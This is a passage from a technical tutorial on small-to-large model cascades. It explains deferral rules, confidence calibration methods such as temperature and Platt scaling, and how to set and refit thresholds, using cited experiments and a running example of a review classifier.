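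Jitkrittum and colleagues demonstrated this problem with photographs from ImageNet. They trained a small model on all the classes and a larger one on every dog photograph but only a fraction of the others. When that fraction was 4% or 2%, deferring based on the small model's confidence alone sent many photographs of other things to the larger model, which had little training on them. Comparing both models' confidence gave clearly better accuracy. When the larger model was trained on every photograph, the comparison added little.

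Comparing the two confidences in this way requires running the large model on every item, so it can't save money, but it shows how much accuracy a better deferral rule could gain.

Noisy labels cause a different kind of waste. The firm's staff may disagree about reviews like "Lovely hotel, shame about the staff", so the recorded label is close to a coin toss, which no model can match more than half the time on average. The classifier is also likely to have low confidence on these reviews, so the usual rule passes them to the large model first without improving accuracy.

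To test this, Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures, so both models were close to guessing on those classes. Much of what confidence-based deferral passed to the large model came from those classes, and it did worse than trained rules over a wide range of deferral rates. They also found a similar weakness when the mix of classes changed between training and use.

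### Training a rule to predict the gain

The trained rules in these tests estimate the gain without calling the large model. A small neural network takes the small model's probabilities for all the labels as input and is trained on held-out items that both models have already answered. Jitkrittum and colleagues compare three training targets.

| Rule | What the network learns to predict | Target for review 417 |
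|---|---|---|
| Diff-01 | 1 if only the large model is right, −1 if only the small model is right, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Diff-Prob | The large model's probability for the true label minus the small model's | 0.80 − 0.38 = 0.42 |
| MaxProb | The large model's top probability; the rule then subtracts the small model's | 0.80 |

Only the large model correctly labelled Review 417, the invented mixed review from the second section. The table uses 0.80 as the large model's assumed probability for the true label. Diff-01 is the most practical target for a firm that uses a closed model, because it requires only knowing whether each answer is right or wrong. The other two targets require the large model's probabilities.

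All three can learn to keep items that the large model would get wrong. With the dog specialist, they improved accuracy most at low deferral rates, where a poor choice of items wastes a large part of the budget. With a generalist, they did almost no better than plain confidence.

A trained rule can also fail. If nothing in the small model's output helps predict the large model's mistakes, the rule can do no better than assume the large model's accuracy is constant, which is the same as ranking by the small model's confidence. Diff-01 also overfitted badly in one test, where the larger model had seen 8% of the photographs without dogs, even though Diff-01's network had only two small hidden layers.

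For the firm's classifier, the rule's inputs would be a more serious limit. ImageNet has many classes, so the small model's probabilities show whether a photograph looks like a dog. With only two labels, the probabilities reduce to a single number. A rule trained on that number can learn little more than the gain in each confidence bin, separately for "positive" and "negative". To learn that the large model is weak on electronics, the rule would need the product category or the text of the review.

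These experiments all used images. Bouchard has since tried the Diff-01 target with language models, using embeddings of the question and the small model's answer as inputs. The table shows how much a cascade of at most two models gained over the best single model at the same budget, averaged over a range of budgets. The untrained score is based on the average entropy of the answer's tokens.

| Test | Untrained score | Trained to predict the small model's correctness | Trained to predict the gain |
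|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.9 points | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |
| TriviaQA | 5.7 points | 5.3 points | 7.2 points |
| Competition mathematics | 2.8 points | 2.1 points | 3.5 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 8.2 points | 6.2 points | 7.6 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 7.0 points | 4.7 points | 7.3 points |

Predicting the gain worked better than predicting correctness on four of the five tests and about equally well on MMLU, but it beat the untrained score on only three. The rules were trained on about 530 to 1,000 questions per test, so more data might help. For a firm with only a few hundred labelled items, an untrained score is the safer choice.

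Adding more models helped even less. In 118 of 135 comparisons, allowing the cascade three to five models instead of two did not improve average accuracy on new questions.

### Predicting the large model's confidence before calling it

Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, estimate the large model's reliability separately when comparing it with the small model. Their cascade passes multiple-choice questions from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to the 70-billion-parameter version. A third model, DeBERTa, predicts the large model's reliability from the question alone. It has only 86 million parameters, so it adds almost no computation.

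They ran the large model once on a set of training questions and divided its answers into ten groups by entropy. They then trained this proxy to predict the large model's average accuracy in each question's group.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its answer normally comes from the last one. Warren and Dras also computed the small model's probabilities for the answer options at earlier layers, which show how early the model settled on an answer and whether that answer changed. A random forest combined these probabilities with the proxy's prediction to estimate the chance that the small model was wrong and the large one right.

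The area under a deferral curve is the average accuracy over all deferral rates. The table gives this area for three ways of choosing which items to defer, along with the AUROC of the proxy's predictions of whether the large model is correct.

| Test | Proxy's AUROC | Top probability only | Layers, no proxy | Layers and proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 0.476 | 77.6% | 78.9% | 78.4% |
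| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.576 | 87.1% | 87.5% | 87.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 0.538 | 70.8% | 71.6% | 72.2% |
| MMLU | 0.724 | 54.1% | 54.4% | 55.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.539 | 50.3% | 51.9% | 51.7% |

The full method beat the small model's top probability on every test, by 0.6 to 1.5 points of average accuracy. Such small differences can mean a much larger reduction in the number of questions deferred to the large model. The full method had to defer only 9% to 18% of the questions to match the accuracy that the top probability achieved by deferring 20%.

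The paper's figures show that its best-known result, a reduction of up to 42.5%, is the reduction in total computation on BoolQ, although the paper describes it as a reduction in deferrals. Deferrals on BoolQ fell by 62%, from 40% to 15.1% of questions. If the small model uses 13 units of computation per question and the large one uses 70, the average falls from 13 + 0.40 × 70 = 41 units to 13 + 0.151 × 70 = 23.6, or by 42.5%. The other reductions ranged from 5.8% to 29.4%.

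The BoolQ result is weak evidence for predicting the large model's confidence, because the proxy did no better than guessing there and the method did slightly better without it. The saving must have come from the small model's layers. The best evidence for the proxy is from MMLU, where its predictions were informative and raised average accuracy by one point. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so the proxy may have learned which ones the large model was good at.

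Knowing the large model's actual confidence would not have helped much more. When Warren and Dras replaced the proxy's prediction with the large model's actual top probability, average accuracy rose by another 0.5 points on MMLU and 1.1 on CommonsenseQA, and by almost nothing on the two science tests.

The random forest's target also fails to distinguish questions that only the small model gets right from those that both models get right. Deferring a question of the first kind replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The Diff-01 target separates the two kinds and needs no extra data.

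### How much a cascade saves on MMLU

In *Confidence-Driven Multi-Scale Model Selection for Cost-Efficient Inference*, Chen, Chen and Yen (2026) tested a simpler system on newer models. Their cascade keeps a small model's answer only if the probability of the chosen option is at least 0.9 and a probe on the model's internal activity predicts that the model knows the answer. Otherwise the question goes to a larger model.

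With Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, the cascade was right on 83.2% of 1,430 MMLU questions. The larger model alone was right on 83.6%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The smaller model alone was right on 70.2%. The cascade passed 836 questions (58%) to the larger model. Passing that many at random would have given an accuracy of about 78.0%, so using the two checks to choose them added about 5 points.

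Chen and colleagues report that the cascade used 36% less computing than the larger model alone. But they count only the computing done by the model that gave each final answer, which leaves out the smaller model's work on the questions it passed on. With that work included, the saving is about 30%.

The small model processes every item, so a cascade saves money only if the share of items the small model handles alone is larger than its cost divided by the large model's. For these two models, that threshold is 8 ÷ 70, or about 11%.

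The cascade did not reach this threshold on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It kept only 21 of the 448 questions for the smaller model. Chen and colleagues report a saving of 4%, but when the smaller model's work on the other questions is included, the cascade cost about 7% more than using the larger model for everything. A cascade that works well on ordinary items can therefore lose money on a batch of hard ones, even if every decision to defer is sensible.

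The probe helped most when the probability threshold was low. When the probability was used alone, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.5 cut accuracy from 83.5% to 74.6%. With the probe added, accuracy fell only to 82.7%. The probe helped mainly by catching wrong answers that the smaller model was confident about.

### Can a cascade beat the large model?

A cascade can be more accurate than its large model only if the small model handles enough items that it gets right and the large model would get wrong. In the running example, the large model is more accurate in every bin, so no confidence threshold can raise the cascade's accuracy above 83.5%. There, the only reason to use the cascade instead of the large model alone is to save money.

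Chen and colleagues found two cases where passing questions from a smaller model to a larger one was slightly more accurate than using the larger model alone. Going from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to a 32-billion-parameter one raised accuracy from 79.5% to 80.0%. Going from the 70-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o raised it from 86.4% to 86.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second cascade also cut the estimated cost by about 60%, which is a much better reason to use it than the gain in accuracy.

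Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, looked for larger improvements and didn't find them. Their small models were two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The task was to grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. On most of the tests, the confidence of one decision model, Jev, distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance, so Jev looked like a good first stage.

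On Jev's most confident mistakes, 96% of the large models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with the 50% expected if the errors had been independent. The best cascade was only 2.7 points more accurate than the best single model, even with thresholds chosen on the test data. But in the main experiment with Jev, the cascade that matched the best large model cost less than half as much on seven of nine tests.

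Confident mistakes also limit how much a cascade can save, because the cascade never defers them. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested Jev on choosing the better of two answers, with GPT-6 as the large model. Some pairs were hard because the worse answer was more elaborately written. On these, deferring every choice with confidence below 0.9 gave 89.1% accuracy, compared with 90.1% for GPT-6 alone. Matching GPT-6's accuracy took a threshold of 0.99, which deferred 76% of the pairs.

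### Setting the threshold from data

The firm can estimate the gain in each bin from its labelled reviews, but the estimate is less certain than either model's accuracy might suggest. Its 95% interval is

interval = g ± 1.96 × √((d − g²) ÷ n)

Here *g* is the gain, *d* the share of reviews on which exactly one model is right, and *n* the number of reviews. Suppose that in the lowest bin the large model corrects 20 of the classifier's mistakes and makes 10 new ones. Then *d* is 0.30, and the gain is 10 points, give or take 11. If *d* is the same in the next two bins, the gain over all three is 10.6 points, give or take about 6. The firm can be confident that deferring these 350 reviews helps, but it can't tell which of the three bins gains most.

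A few wide bins are therefore better than many narrow ones for this decision. The firm should also test the threshold on separate reviews. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, the largest gain for a cascade starting with Jev fell from 2.0 points to 1.5 when they chose the threshold on separate data.

The options for how many items to defer should include none. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested cascades that began with the most accurate model and passed the items it was least confident about to other models. Moderate deferral helped with some types of error. For one type, every deferral rate above zero lowered accuracy, and selecting the rate on separate data always gave zero.

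## What miscalibrated confidence does to deferral and override, and how to correct it

Miscalibration does harm when the firm, its software or the large model treats the confidence as a probability. A threshold tested on labelled reviews avoids that problem, but it can still fail if the confidence hardly varies or the reviews later change. The table lists these problems separately.

| Fault | How it appears in labelled data | Effect on deferral | Effect on overrides |
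|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Accuracy is below confidence | Too few items deferred, wrong answers kept | Justified overrides suppressed |
| Underconfidence | Accuracy is above confidence | Needless calls | Right labels replaced with wrong ones |
| Near-constant confidence | A few values cover nearly all items | Small changes in the threshold defer almost nothing or almost everything | No guide to which labels to override |
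| Shift | Old and new items with the same confidence differ in accuracy | The old threshold keeps more mistakes or wastes calls | The old rule favours the wrong model |

### Confidence that is too high or too low

In the running example, the classifier is right on only 66% of the reviews with a mean confidence of 0.75. Suppose the firm uses the steadier large model, which is right on 93% of reviews, and that a wrong label costs $1 and a call costs 10 cents. Deferring then saves money wherever the large model is over 10 percentage points more accurate than the classifier. A firm that takes the classifier's confidence literally will therefore defer reviews with confidence below 0.83.

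This rule keeps the 200 labels with a mean confidence of 0.85, but only 78% of them are right. Deferring them would remove 30 wrong labels for $20, so the overconfidence costs the firm $10. Underconfidence wastes money on calls instead. If the classifier gave a confidence of 0.80 to the 450 reviews in its top bin, where it is right 92% of the time, the firm would spend $45 under the same rule to remove 9 wrong labels.

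Miscalibrated confidence also leads to wrong override decisions. Suppose the firm's software keeps the classifier's label when the classifier's confidence is higher than the first large model's accuracy in that bin. In the top bin, the classifier's confidence is 0.96 and the large model's accuracy is 94%, so the software keeps the classifier's labels, although only 92% of them are right. Letting the large model override them would have produced 9 more correct labels. Conversely, if a classifier is right on 80% of a group but reports a confidence of 0.65, the software will let a large model with 70% accuracy override it, and accuracy on that group will fall by 10 points.

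When the large model is shown the small model's confidence, a miscalibrated value may mislead it directly, since Gemma relied more on advice when the advice's stated accuracy was higher. The firm should therefore put a corrected confidence in the prompt.

In *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested a cascade with a severely overconfident small model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model they had trained to solve mathematics problems. The cascade deferred a problem to a 32-billion-parameter model when the small model's stated confidence was below 0.69, the large model's accuracy. Only 1.0% of the problems fell below that threshold. The cascade answered 57.6% of all the problems correctly, compared with 69.0% for the large model alone.

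### What an order-preserving correction can repair

The usual remedy is a function that converts each confidence into a more accurate probability. If the function always rises, it preserves the order of the items. If it turns 0.85 into 0.78, for example, the firm will keep the same reviews with a threshold of 0.78 as it did before with 0.85. Shen proves this holds for every threshold, so the available combinations of coverage and error rate and the AUROC all stay the same.

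After correction, a threshold of 0.78 means the classifier should be right on about 78% of reviews with confidence close to the threshold. It is usually right more often on reviews above it. In the example, it is right on 87.7% of the reviews in its top two bins.

Correction can therefore fix overconfidence and underconfidence, where confidence may rank the answers usefully but the threshold is in the wrong place. It can't fix near-constant confidence, because correction adds no information about which answers are right. In Shen's tests on a set of science questions, one correction reduced the expected calibration error of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.497 to 0.022. The model was right on 33.7% of the questions, and the AUROC of its confidence was still only 0.522, barely above the chance level of 0.5.

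### Fitting the corrections

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. For a two-label classifier, it divides the difference between the raw scores by a number T, called the temperature:

corrected confidence = σ(logit(c) ÷ T)

Here logit(c) is log(c ÷ (1 − c)), and σ turns a logit back into a probability. A temperature above 1 moves confidences towards 0.5. The firm uses labelled reviews to choose the T that minimises the log loss, which is the average of −log of the probability given to the actual outcome. For the classifier in the running example, the best T is about 1.35.

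With more than two labels, dividing the raw scores by T can slightly change the order of inputs by confidence. Complaints A and B in the second section both had a top probability of 0.50, but a temperature of 2 would lower these to 0.44 and 0.41.

Platt scaling adds a second adjustable number:

corrected confidence = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

The slope *a* stretches or compresses the scale, and the bias *b* moves every confidence up or down. The firm should fit both parameters twice, once to predict whether the classifier is right and once to predict whether the large model is right. The table shows the results for the classifier and the steadier large model.

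| Mean confidence | Classifier right | Temperature scaling, T = 1.35 | Platt scaling, a = 0.82, b = −0.20 | Steadier large model right | Platt scaling, a = 0.15, b = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 50% | 54% | 49% | 91% | 91% |
| 0.65 | 56% | 61% | 58% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.75 | 66% | 69% | 67% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.85 | 78% | 78% | 77% | 93% | 93% |
| 0.96 | 92% | 91% | 92% | 94% | 94% |

Temperature scaling works fairly well for the classifier, but it can't fit the classifier's confidence to the accuracy of the steadier large model. Raising a confidence of 0.55 to 0.91 requires a very low temperature, while lowering 0.96 to 0.94 requires a temperature above 1. Platt scaling can fit this model because its bias term raises the low confidences. The fitted slope is small because the classifier's confidence hardly predicts this model's accuracy.

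Temperature scaling also can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it. Shen proves that if all of a model's confidences are above 0.5 and its accuracy is below 0.5, its calibration error after scaling is larger than 0.5 minus the accuracy. This limit applied to eight of the 22 combinations of model and test. For a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model that was right on 25.5% of the science questions, temperature scaling reduced the error from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030.

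Isotonic regression can also correct confidence, but it gives every item in a merged group the same value. In Shen's tests, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence values from 20.2 to 5.3, leaving fewer thresholds to choose from. Its calibration error was similar to Platt scaling's.

Per-bin correction replaces each confidence with the measured accuracy in its bin. A confidence of 0.75 becomes 0.66 for the classifier and 0.76 for the first large model. Unlike isotonic regression, per-bin correction can reflect a drop in the large model's accuracy at high confidence. But each corrected value has the same uncertainty as the bin's measured accuracy, about 8 percentage points either way for the classifier's 0.66. The firm can use the original confidences to break ties within a bin.

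Subtracting the two Platt-scaled values gives an estimate of the gain from deferral. For the steadier large model, the estimates are 42, 34, 25, 16 and 2 points, close to the measured gains of 41, 36, 26, 15 and 2. The subtraction can also change which reviews the firm defers first, even though each correction on its own preserves the order. With the first large model, the gain is highest in the second bin, so with accurate corrections the firm would defer that bin before the lowest one.

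### When the confidence hardly varies

A nearly constant confidence can look well calibrated. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous (2026) asked a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model to identify food in photographs. The model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.011 but an AUROC of 0.56. The average probability of the tokens in its answers had a higher calibration error, 0.053, but an AUROC of 0.95. The firm should therefore replace a near-constant signal instead of recalibrating it.

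*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) shows how much behaviour varies among current small models. The study used 1,200 conversations in which high-school students explained their mathematics to a chatbot. The models made 2,100 yes-or-no judgements about whether a student had met a criterion, and a judgement counted as correct if it matched the majority view of three human experts.

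Each small model stated its confidence from 0 to 100. Burleigh paired each small model with a large one from the same company and chose the threshold that made the cascade cheapest while keeping its kappa within 0.02 of the large model's. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If no threshold kept kappa within that range, Burleigh chose the one with the highest kappa.

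| Small model | AUROC | Distinct confidences | Items passed on | Kappa, small model | Kappa, cascade | Kappa, large model | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 13 | 7% | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.757 | 36 | 47% | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.678 | 3 | 13% | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 | 81% |

The Claude cascade was the best of the three. Its kappa was 0.017 below the large model's, a difference that could be due to chance, but the 95% interval includes losses of up to 0.039. Part of its success comes from the small model, Claude Haiku, which was nearly as good as the large one. Using Haiku alone would have saved 83% of the cost.

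GPT-5.4 nano was underconfident, with an average confidence about 6 points below its accuracy. Burleigh blames this for the 47% of items passed to the large model, but that explanation doesn't fit the method. The procedure set the threshold from the data and used only the order of the confidences, so an order-preserving correction would have moved the threshold and passed on the same items. More likely, many items had to be passed on because GPT-5.4 nano was much less accurate than the large model and its confidence was only a moderately good guide to its mistakes. Underconfidence would have mattered if Burleigh had fixed the threshold in advance.

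Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's confidence was nearly constant, and no threshold met the condition. About 87% of its confidences were 0.99 or higher, and 0.99 was the highest threshold tested, so the cascade couldn't send any of those items to the large model. The cascade's kappa stayed 0.026 below the large model's, more than chance would explain. The signal still had some value, because the cascade's kappa was 0.043 above the small model's and also higher than the GPT cascade's, at less than a third of the cost.

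The study covers only four mathematics problems, and Burleigh chose and evaluated the thresholds on the same data. However, choosing and evaluating them on separate parts of the data changed the kappas by at most 0.002.

### Training a better confidence into the small model

If the ranking is poor and no better signal is available, the firm can retrain the small model using one of three methods.

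Gatekeeper, which Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025) introduced in *I Know What I Don't Know*, fine-tunes a small model that has already learned its task. It treats right and wrong answers differently:

loss = α × loss on right answers + (1 − α) × loss on wrong answers

For a right answer, the loss is −log of the probability of the true label, which rewards higher confidence. For a wrong answer, it is

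sum over labels of p × log(p × number of labels)

The loss is zero when the classifier gives every label the same probability. When the firm's classifier is wrong, the loss is 0.03 at a confidence of 0.62 and 0.49 at 0.95, so training penalizes confident mistakes the most.

Lower values of α improved the ranking and the choice of items to defer for both image and language models, but made the small model less accurate. Rabanser and colleagues describe the method as calibration but don't report a calibration error. The loss also doesn't train the model to give calibrated confidence. If it worked perfectly on a two-label task, every right answer would have a confidence of 1 and every wrong one 0.5. The ranking would be perfect, but none of the answers at 0.5 would be right, while calibration would require half of them to be.

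Better ranking also doesn't guarantee a better cascade. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, trained Gatekeeper on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and used a fixed threshold of 0.7. They measured how much of the possible improvement over random deferral each version achieved across all deferral rates. With α at 0.1, this share was 0.861, but the cascade was right on only 58.4% of the pictures. With α at 0.9, the share was 0.686 and accuracy was 92.2%. The share doesn't account for lost accuracy in the small model or a badly placed threshold, so the firm should compare the accuracy of whole cascades after resetting the threshold for each.

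Self-REF teaches a language model to add one of two special tokens after its answer, meaning "confident" or "unconfident". Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, first have the model answer the training questions, then add the "confident" token to its right answers and the "unconfident" token to its wrong ones. They fine-tune the model on the results, but exclude the text of wrong answers from the loss so that the model doesn't learn to repeat them. The confidence is

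p(confident) ÷ (p(confident) + p(unconfident))

This formula resembles P(True), but here the model has learned from its own mistakes when to use each token. With Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, Self-REF had to send 39% of MMLU questions to the large model to match its accuracy. A version that used token probabilities after ordinary fine-tuning had to send 90%. Self-REF also had to send the fewest questions on the other three tests, between 40% and 65%.

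This is good evidence that Self-REF ranks answers better, but the evidence on calibration is mixed. On MMLU, Self-REF had a lower calibration error than the fine-tuned token probabilities (0.040 against 0.081) but a worse Brier score (0.320 against 0.206). A constant confidence of 0.5 would give a Brier score of 0.25, so 0.320 is hard to reconcile with such a low calibration error. The two figures may be based on different definitions.

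Self-REF also lost much of its advantage when tested on new questions. After training on OpenbookQA, the smaller Llama had to send 70% of MMLU questions to the larger model. That meant nearly twice as many calls to the larger model, though Chuang and colleagues describe the loss as slight.

Zhang and colleagues developed COREA, which uses reinforcement learning. The small model answers each training problem eight times and states a confidence each time. Each answer earns one reward for being right, another for following the required format, and a third for its confidence:

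confidence reward = −|share of the eight answers that were right − stated confidence|

If six of the eight answers are right, a stated confidence of 0.75 scores 0 and one of 0.95 scores −0.20. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average results on six sets of questions.

| Training and confidence signal | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, stated confidence | 52.8% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
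| Reinforcement learning without the confidence reward, stated confidence | 66.9% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| The same model, with a probe | 66.9% | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| COREA, stated confidence | 67.8% | 0.12 | 0.72 |

COREA improved both calibration and ranking. When the model was trained without the confidence reward, calibration error fell by about as much as accuracy rose and the AUROC didn't improve, so the model seems to have become more accurate without its confidence getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probe on this model's internal activity ranked answers as well as COREA did. Platt scaling might correct the probe's higher calibration error, so a firm that can read the model's activity may not need to retrain the model's stated confidence.

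On new mathematics tests, the COREA cascade cost 21.5% less than the large model alone and was 1.7 points less accurate. On non-mathematical tests, it saved 16.8% with the same drop in accuracy. It saved only 6.7% on problems like those used in training, where it sent 60% of the items to the large model. The savings were limited partly because the large model was less than five times the size of the small one.

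Other evidence suggests that a confidence reward doesn't always improve the ranking. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines a reward for right answers with a penalty based on the Brier score. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used this reward to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its calibration error fell, but its AUROC did not rise. Before training, fewer than 5% of the model's stated confidences were below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces, so it had few chances to reinforce low confidences on wrong answers.

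Wang and colleagues avoid this by first fine-tuning the model on a wide range of confidences. The target for each answer is the average of the share of right answers to that question and the answer's own result, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. This step improved calibration and ranking for five reinforcement-learning methods, with similar accuracy. Zhang and colleagues improved ranking without such a step, but their model started at the level of guessing. The firm should therefore check both calibration and ranking after training.

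### When the data change

A correction or threshold depends on the data used to fit it. Suppose next month's reviews are more sarcastic, and the classifier is right on only 60% of the reviews it labels with 0.85 confidence. If the mix of confidences stays the same, the firm will defer as many reviews as usual and its costs will look normal, but the labels it keeps will contain many more mistakes.

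Ferdous tested this with photographs. A threshold set on clean photographs kept 90% of the answers from a compressed 2-billion-parameter model, including wrong answers for 2% of all photographs. With severe glare, the same threshold kept 65% of the answers, including wrong answers for 12% of all photographs. A compressed 7-billion-parameter model deferred more of the degraded photographs and kept no wrong answers. But each condition had only 100 photographs. In the darkest condition, the larger model kept 39 answers, and finding no mistakes in 39 answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to 9%.

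The deferral rate can also move in the wrong direction. When Mitra and colleagues gradually degraded the CIFAR-10 pictures, their cascade's accuracy fell from 92.2% to between 80% and 85%. The share of pictures deferred also fell, from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%, even though deferral should have become more useful. A firm that tracked only its costs would have seen an improvement. On a harder set with 100 classes, severe noise reduced both models to about 10% accuracy or less, so no deferral threshold could have fixed the problem.

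Refitting can correct a shift in the scale of the confidence, but it can't restore the confidence's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Shen chose thresholds on science questions to keep the error rate below 20%, then applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 points. Temperature scaling fitted separately to each test reduced the excess for one Gemma model from 12.6 points to 0.9, mainly by keeping far fewer answers. It didn't help Llama 3.1 8B, which stayed about 30 points over the limit because its confidence ranked TruthfulQA answers only slightly better than chance.

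### Setting the threshold and refitting it

The firm can combine these checks in the following routine:

1. Collect labelled reviews that are new to the classifier, run both models on them, and set some aside for a final test.
2. Draw both models' accuracy against confidence. If the confidence barely varies or deferral gains no more than it would at random, choose another signal before going further.
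3. Fit one correction to the classifier's results and another to the large model's. Platt scaling is a good default if accuracy changes smoothly, and per-bin correction is safer if the large model's accuracy falls at high confidence.
4. Calculate accuracy and cost for a few thresholds, including deferring nothing and deferring everything, and choose the cheapest one that meets the firm's limit on mistakes.
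5. Test the chosen threshold once on the reviews set aside.

If the limit on mistakes is strict, the firm should compare it with the top of the likely range of error rates, not the measured rate. Suppose the firm accepts at most 15% wrong labels among those it keeps from the classifier. In the running example, 8% of the labels in the top bin and 12.3% of those in the top two bins are wrong, so keeping both bins seems acceptable by the measured rate.

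Shen uses the Clopper–Pearson method to find an upper limit on the true error rate. To allow for trying several thresholds, Shen divides the accepted 5% risk of being wrong by the number tried. With five thresholds, the upper limits are about 12% for the top bin and 16% for the top two, so the firm can be confident only about the top bin.

Such guarantees need a lot of data. With 200 questions for each test, Shen could guarantee an error rate of at most 20% for only three of the 22 combinations of model and test, and none could meet a 10% limit.

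A limit on poor answers across all items can allow a much higher rate of them among the answers a small model keeps. *RouteNLP* (2026) sets thresholds using 500 examples for each task and model, and aims for the system to keep a poor answer on at most 5% of all items. If a small model kept only a fifth of the items, a quarter of its kept answers could be poor within that limit. RouteNLP also takes its threshold from the uncertainty of correctly handled items, which directly limits needless deferrals rather than the mistakes the system keeps. Its measured failure rate of 4.2%, with an interval of 2.5% to 6.6%, is therefore better evidence than the stated guarantee.

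What the firm has to redo later depends on what has changed.

| Change | Data to collect again | What to refit |
|---|---|---|
| New large model, prompt or settings | Large model's answers | Large-model correction and threshold |
| New, retrained or compressed small model | Small model's answers and confidences | Both corrections and threshold |
| New kind of review | Labels and both models' results | Both corrections and threshold |

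Replacing the small model affects the large-model correction, which starts from the small model's confidence. In the shown condition, the firm must also rerun the large model because its prompt will contain different labels. Even a compressed version of the same small model counts as a new one. In Ferdous's tests, storing the 2-billion-parameter model's weights in 4 bits lowered its accuracy by only 1.6 points but reduced the AUROC of its token probabilities from 0.95 to 0.80.

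To notice changes in the data, the firm should regularly have people label a random sample of both kept and deferred reviews. The sample must include kept reviews because confident mistakes occur only among them. If 8% of the kept labels are normally wrong, 15 or more mistakes in a sample of 100 kept reviews would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so that result is a good reason to refit. To refit, the firm has to run both models on a fresh random sample, because its everyday records contain the large model's answers only for deferred reviews.
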